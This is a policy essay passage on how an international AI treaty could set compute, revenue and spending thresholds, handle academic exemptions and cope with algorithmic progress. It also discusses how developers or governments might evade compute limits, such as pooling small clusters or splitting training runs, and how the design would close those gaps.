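A revenue test in a treaty would leave out the member states' own laboratories and armies. Halden has no customers, so it would escape, like the investor-funded labs that escape the American state laws. If a treaty exempted developers with less than $500 million in sales, a government could exempt its most ambitious project by moving it into a ministry.

A spending test would in principle cover Halden, whose $1.5 billion budget counts as spending, but other countries would have to audit its government's finances to check. Military budgets are often secret, and a government can supply chips, electricity and staff that never appear in a laboratory's accounts. Spending also depends on wages. If two laboratories each employ 1,000 researchers, one at $500,000 a year and the other at $100,000, the first spends $400 million more a year for the same amount of work.

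Changes in exchange rates would also move developers across a revenue or spending threshold, as they do with companies under the global minimum tax. A mistaken exemption from an AI treaty could leave a dangerous model unexamined, which is more serious than a government losing some tax.

New York's original cost test would have priced every run at published American rates, which suggests a way to avoid national price differences. But if every country used the same price list, the cost test would amount to a compute test with an added conversion from compute to money.

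A user count doesn't cover a military system or a model that a lab uses only internally. Headcount is easy to understate, and it will become less informative as AI does more of the work. In a later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect.

Training compute avoids most of these difficulties. An operation is the same in Shanghai as in Texas, and performing large numbers of them requires chips that only a few companies make. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for regulating compute: governments can detect it, restrict access to it and measure it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the companies that own them.

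Checking how people use the chips is harder. Ansari notes that existing rules rely on developers to report their own compute figures. Chips that reliably meter their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to become widespread.

Small clusters are also hard to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably spot a data center with about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide it, because its cooling equipment stands out. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-meter container. Enforcing a 16-chip limit would therefore depend on sales records, whistleblowers and owners who obey the law.

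Military sites would be hard to verify under any test. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that states may refuse to let anyone track the chips in sensitive military data centers, and may stockpile chips before a treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks at sensitive sites and give foreign inspectors less physical access. A government that hid a large cluster would at least be violating a treaty based on compute, whereas under a revenue test it could run the same cluster openly if it earned no revenue.

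### Uneven exemptions and pooled runs

If a treaty let each country choose its own exemptions, countries might compete for developers by exempting more of them. Suppose a generous exemption brings a country $100 million in benefits and causes $1 billion in expected harm, spread evenly across the world's population. A country with 1 percent of that population would bear $10 million of the harm and gain $90 million overall, while the rest of the world would lose $990 million.

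A developer might benefit from another country's exemptions without moving its staff. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country with an employee in a second who remotely operates chips in a third. Their draft would make each government responsible for stopping prohibited research within its own territory. Belfield would let countries import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their rules, so a country that exempted too many developers could lose access to those imports.

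Small clusters could also reach the ban at 10^24 operations by working together. On the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s perform 10^22 operations in 7.3 days, so 100 such clusters could perform 10^24 in the same time. Their chips would cost about $50 million. In practice it would take longer, because scattered clusters lose time exchanging data. If a treaty let startups own unmonitored clusters of 160 H100s, ten startups would have enough chips to do this.

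To prevent this, the draft treats chips that work together as a single cluster, wherever they are. It also limits the memory of unmonitored clusters, which makes it harder to train a large model on them. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious data transfers, but a skilled adversary might be able to disguise them.

The draft sets its limits for each training run, so a developer could also split up its training over time by stopping after 10^22 operations, saving the model and resuming in a new run. A treaty should make clear that successive runs on the same model count together.

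### A treaty in two parts

A treaty could deal with these problems by separating the rules that protect other countries from those that mainly affect a developer's costs. The design below is an original sketch that borrows from existing laws and proposals and would work with either high or low compute thresholds.

Bans, chip declarations and inspections would depend on compute alone, so a startup, a university and an army would face the same limits. Paperwork, fees and routine audits would depend on revenue or spending, whichever puts the developer in the higher class. State laboratories would automatically count as large, which would avoid arguments about secret budgets.

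| Duty | What triggers it | Small developer | Large developer or state laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay below the training ban | Training compute | Same limit | Same limit |
| Declare chip clusters | Speed and memory of the chips | Same limit | Same limit |
| Get approval for monitored runs | Training compute | Short standard form | Full application |
| Admit inspectors | Training compute and chips | No charge | Pays a fee |
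| Audit of records and procedures | A monitored run or cluster | Every three years | Every year |

Cheaper paperwork is especially valuable if the compute thresholds are low. An application that cost $20,000 to prepare would more than double the cost of a run of 10^22 operations but add only 1.4 percent to the cost of a run of 10^24 operations.

The technical body could reduce that cost without giving up information by publishing complete training programs that it has already reviewed. The MIRI draft already limits monitored runs to methods on an approved list, and it requires developers to submit their training code and data. A small developer that used a published program unchanged would need to submit only its data and the planned size of the run. Bradford's ready-made pension plans work in a similar way.

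Developers might not have to pay fees. In the MIRI draft, the members of the governing council, initially the United States and China, pay for the technical body. If governments wanted developers to contribute, they could charge fees proportional to their AI spending. A lab with $3 billion from investors and no sales would pay a substantial amount, while a startup with a dozen employees would pay almost nothing.

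The money tests would be as imprecise as before, but misclassifying a developer would do less damage. If a falling currency moved a developer into the small class, it would pay lower fees and have a couple fewer audits, but would still need approval for its training runs. Countries could set their own size classes, since a generous one wouldn't exempt anybody from inspection. Inspectors would learn less from less frequent audits, so they should be able to order an extra one when something looks wrong.

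A treaty that bans large training runs favors companies that trained large models before the treaty, because they can keep selling those models while newcomers can't build rivals. Exempting newcomers would defeat the purpose of the ban, since their models could be just as dangerous. Governments could instead require the established companies to license their models to competitors on fair terms.

### A sketch of an academic exemption

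A two-part treaty could still make some allowance for academic research. Under the exemption sketched here, registered laboratories could start a medium-sized training run after giving notice, without waiting for approval. The training ban, chip declarations and inspections would still apply. The figures are illustrative, based on the MIRI draft's thresholds.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Limit per site | 10^23 operations a year in runs started without approval |
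| National cap | 10^25 operations a year across all registered sites |
| Registration | The site names a responsible scientist and lists its chips and research plans |
| Review | A national office screens the plans, and the treaty's technical body checks a sample |
| Expiry | The exemption ends after five years unless the parties renew it |

The site limit allows about $140,000 of computing a year at the price given earlier. A laboratory could train a protein model with 5 × 10^22 operations as soon as it had given notice. A second run of 6 × 10^22 that year would take it over the limit and need ordinary approval. Runs of up to 10^22 wouldn't count toward the limit, because anyone may do them.

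A "site" should mean the whole university, including its institutes and any companies it controls, so that it can't multiply its allowance by creating new departments. The exemption shouldn't apply to a model that a company has commissioned or plans to acquire, because companies could otherwise use universities to get around the treaty.

The national cap follows the Chemical Weapons Convention's limit of 1 tonne per country, but a cap works less well for computing. To ensure that a country's exempt runs couldn't add up to a banned model, negotiators would have to set its cap at 10^24 operations. Split among 200 universities, that would give each 5 × 10^21, half of what anyone may use in a single run without asking. A cap of 10^25 would leave room for 100 sites at their full limit, but it couldn't rule out sites pooling their runs to produce a banned model.

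The higher cap would still be useful as a warning. If a country's exempt total tripled in a year, inspectors would have a reason to look more closely. Registered sites would report their runs, so officials could add up the total, which they can't do for the exempt chemical laboratories.

Reviewing research plans would probably matter more than either limit. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developing about half of these innovations took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 operations, which would cost about $1,400. Any compute limit that allows useful academic work would allow such experiments too. Testing whether an idea still works in a large model takes much more compute, so the limits would slow algorithmic research without stopping it.

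Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify or support restrictions on research, including registering research plans in advance and reviewing papers before publication. Under the academic exemption, every site would register its plans, but only work close to a restricted topic would need review before publication. A team that uses AI to study crop diseases could publish as usual.

### Algorithmic progress

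Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lower rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in about four years, and anyone could then train it without oversight. At the higher rate, the same drop would happen in little more than a year.

Officials could lower the thresholds to keep up. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change them immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses unless the governing council approves it within 30 days. Each reduction would bring more startups and universities under the treaty, and the academic limits would have to fall as well. A fixed exemption could become dangerous without anyone deciding to expand it, which is a good reason to make exemptions expire.

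Algorithmic progress is an even bigger problem for a revenue exemption, because it makes training dangerous models affordable for developers with little money, whom a revenue test exempts. Barnett thinks compute-based rules would probably stop working, with or without exemptions, if a single consumer chip were eventually enough to train such a model.

### The burden on science

Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that limiting training compute wouldn't by itself halt AI development, because data and algorithms would keep improving. For the same reason, Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as compute. They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea and hope to keep the restrictions narrow.

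Even narrow restrictions could affect many academics. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, while about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. An academic exemption could spare a biologist some delays, but it would hardly help someone who studies how to train general-purpose models more efficiently, because the restrictions target that work. Governments could leave such research unrestricted by regulating only the frontier, as Belfield proposes, but their compute thresholds would then become outdated sooner.

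Some harmful uses of AI need so little compute that no threshold could prevent them without disrupting science. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) simulated disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and other campaigns that rely on small models. Ten V100s, chips two generations older than the H100, would be enough for any of them. The ordinary academic and business tasks in the study, such as predicting protein structures and transcribing customer calls, all needed more compute than the harmful campaigns. Countries would do better to handle fraud and disinformation through other laws than to lower a treaty's compute thresholds.

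### Exemptions as cover

A government could disguise a military project as university research, giving it both state money and an academic exemption. This would be more worrying than rogue academics working without government support. Scher expects those academics to make progress slowly or through a new approach to AI, if at all.

The sketched exemption would give such a project limited cover, because it would still have to declare its chips and inspectors could still visit. Inspectors could also investigate suspected undeclared sites. The MIRI draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. If a country had 100 registered academic sites and inspectors used all 20 inspections on them each year, they could visit each site once every five years.

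However, these inspections require consensus in the governing council, whose first members are the United States and China. Read literally, the draft would let either country block an inspection of its own laboratories. Both could still use their intelligence services to check on each other, but a treaty with an academic exemption should not let a country veto its own inspection.

Finke describes raising the compute limit in steps as certain conditions are met. If governments later decided to loosen the treaty this way, they could raise the limit first for registered academic laboratories, which already report their runs, and see how well monitoring worked before raising it for companies. Good results from small academic runs would be weak evidence that much larger runs are safe, so each further step would need its own evidence.
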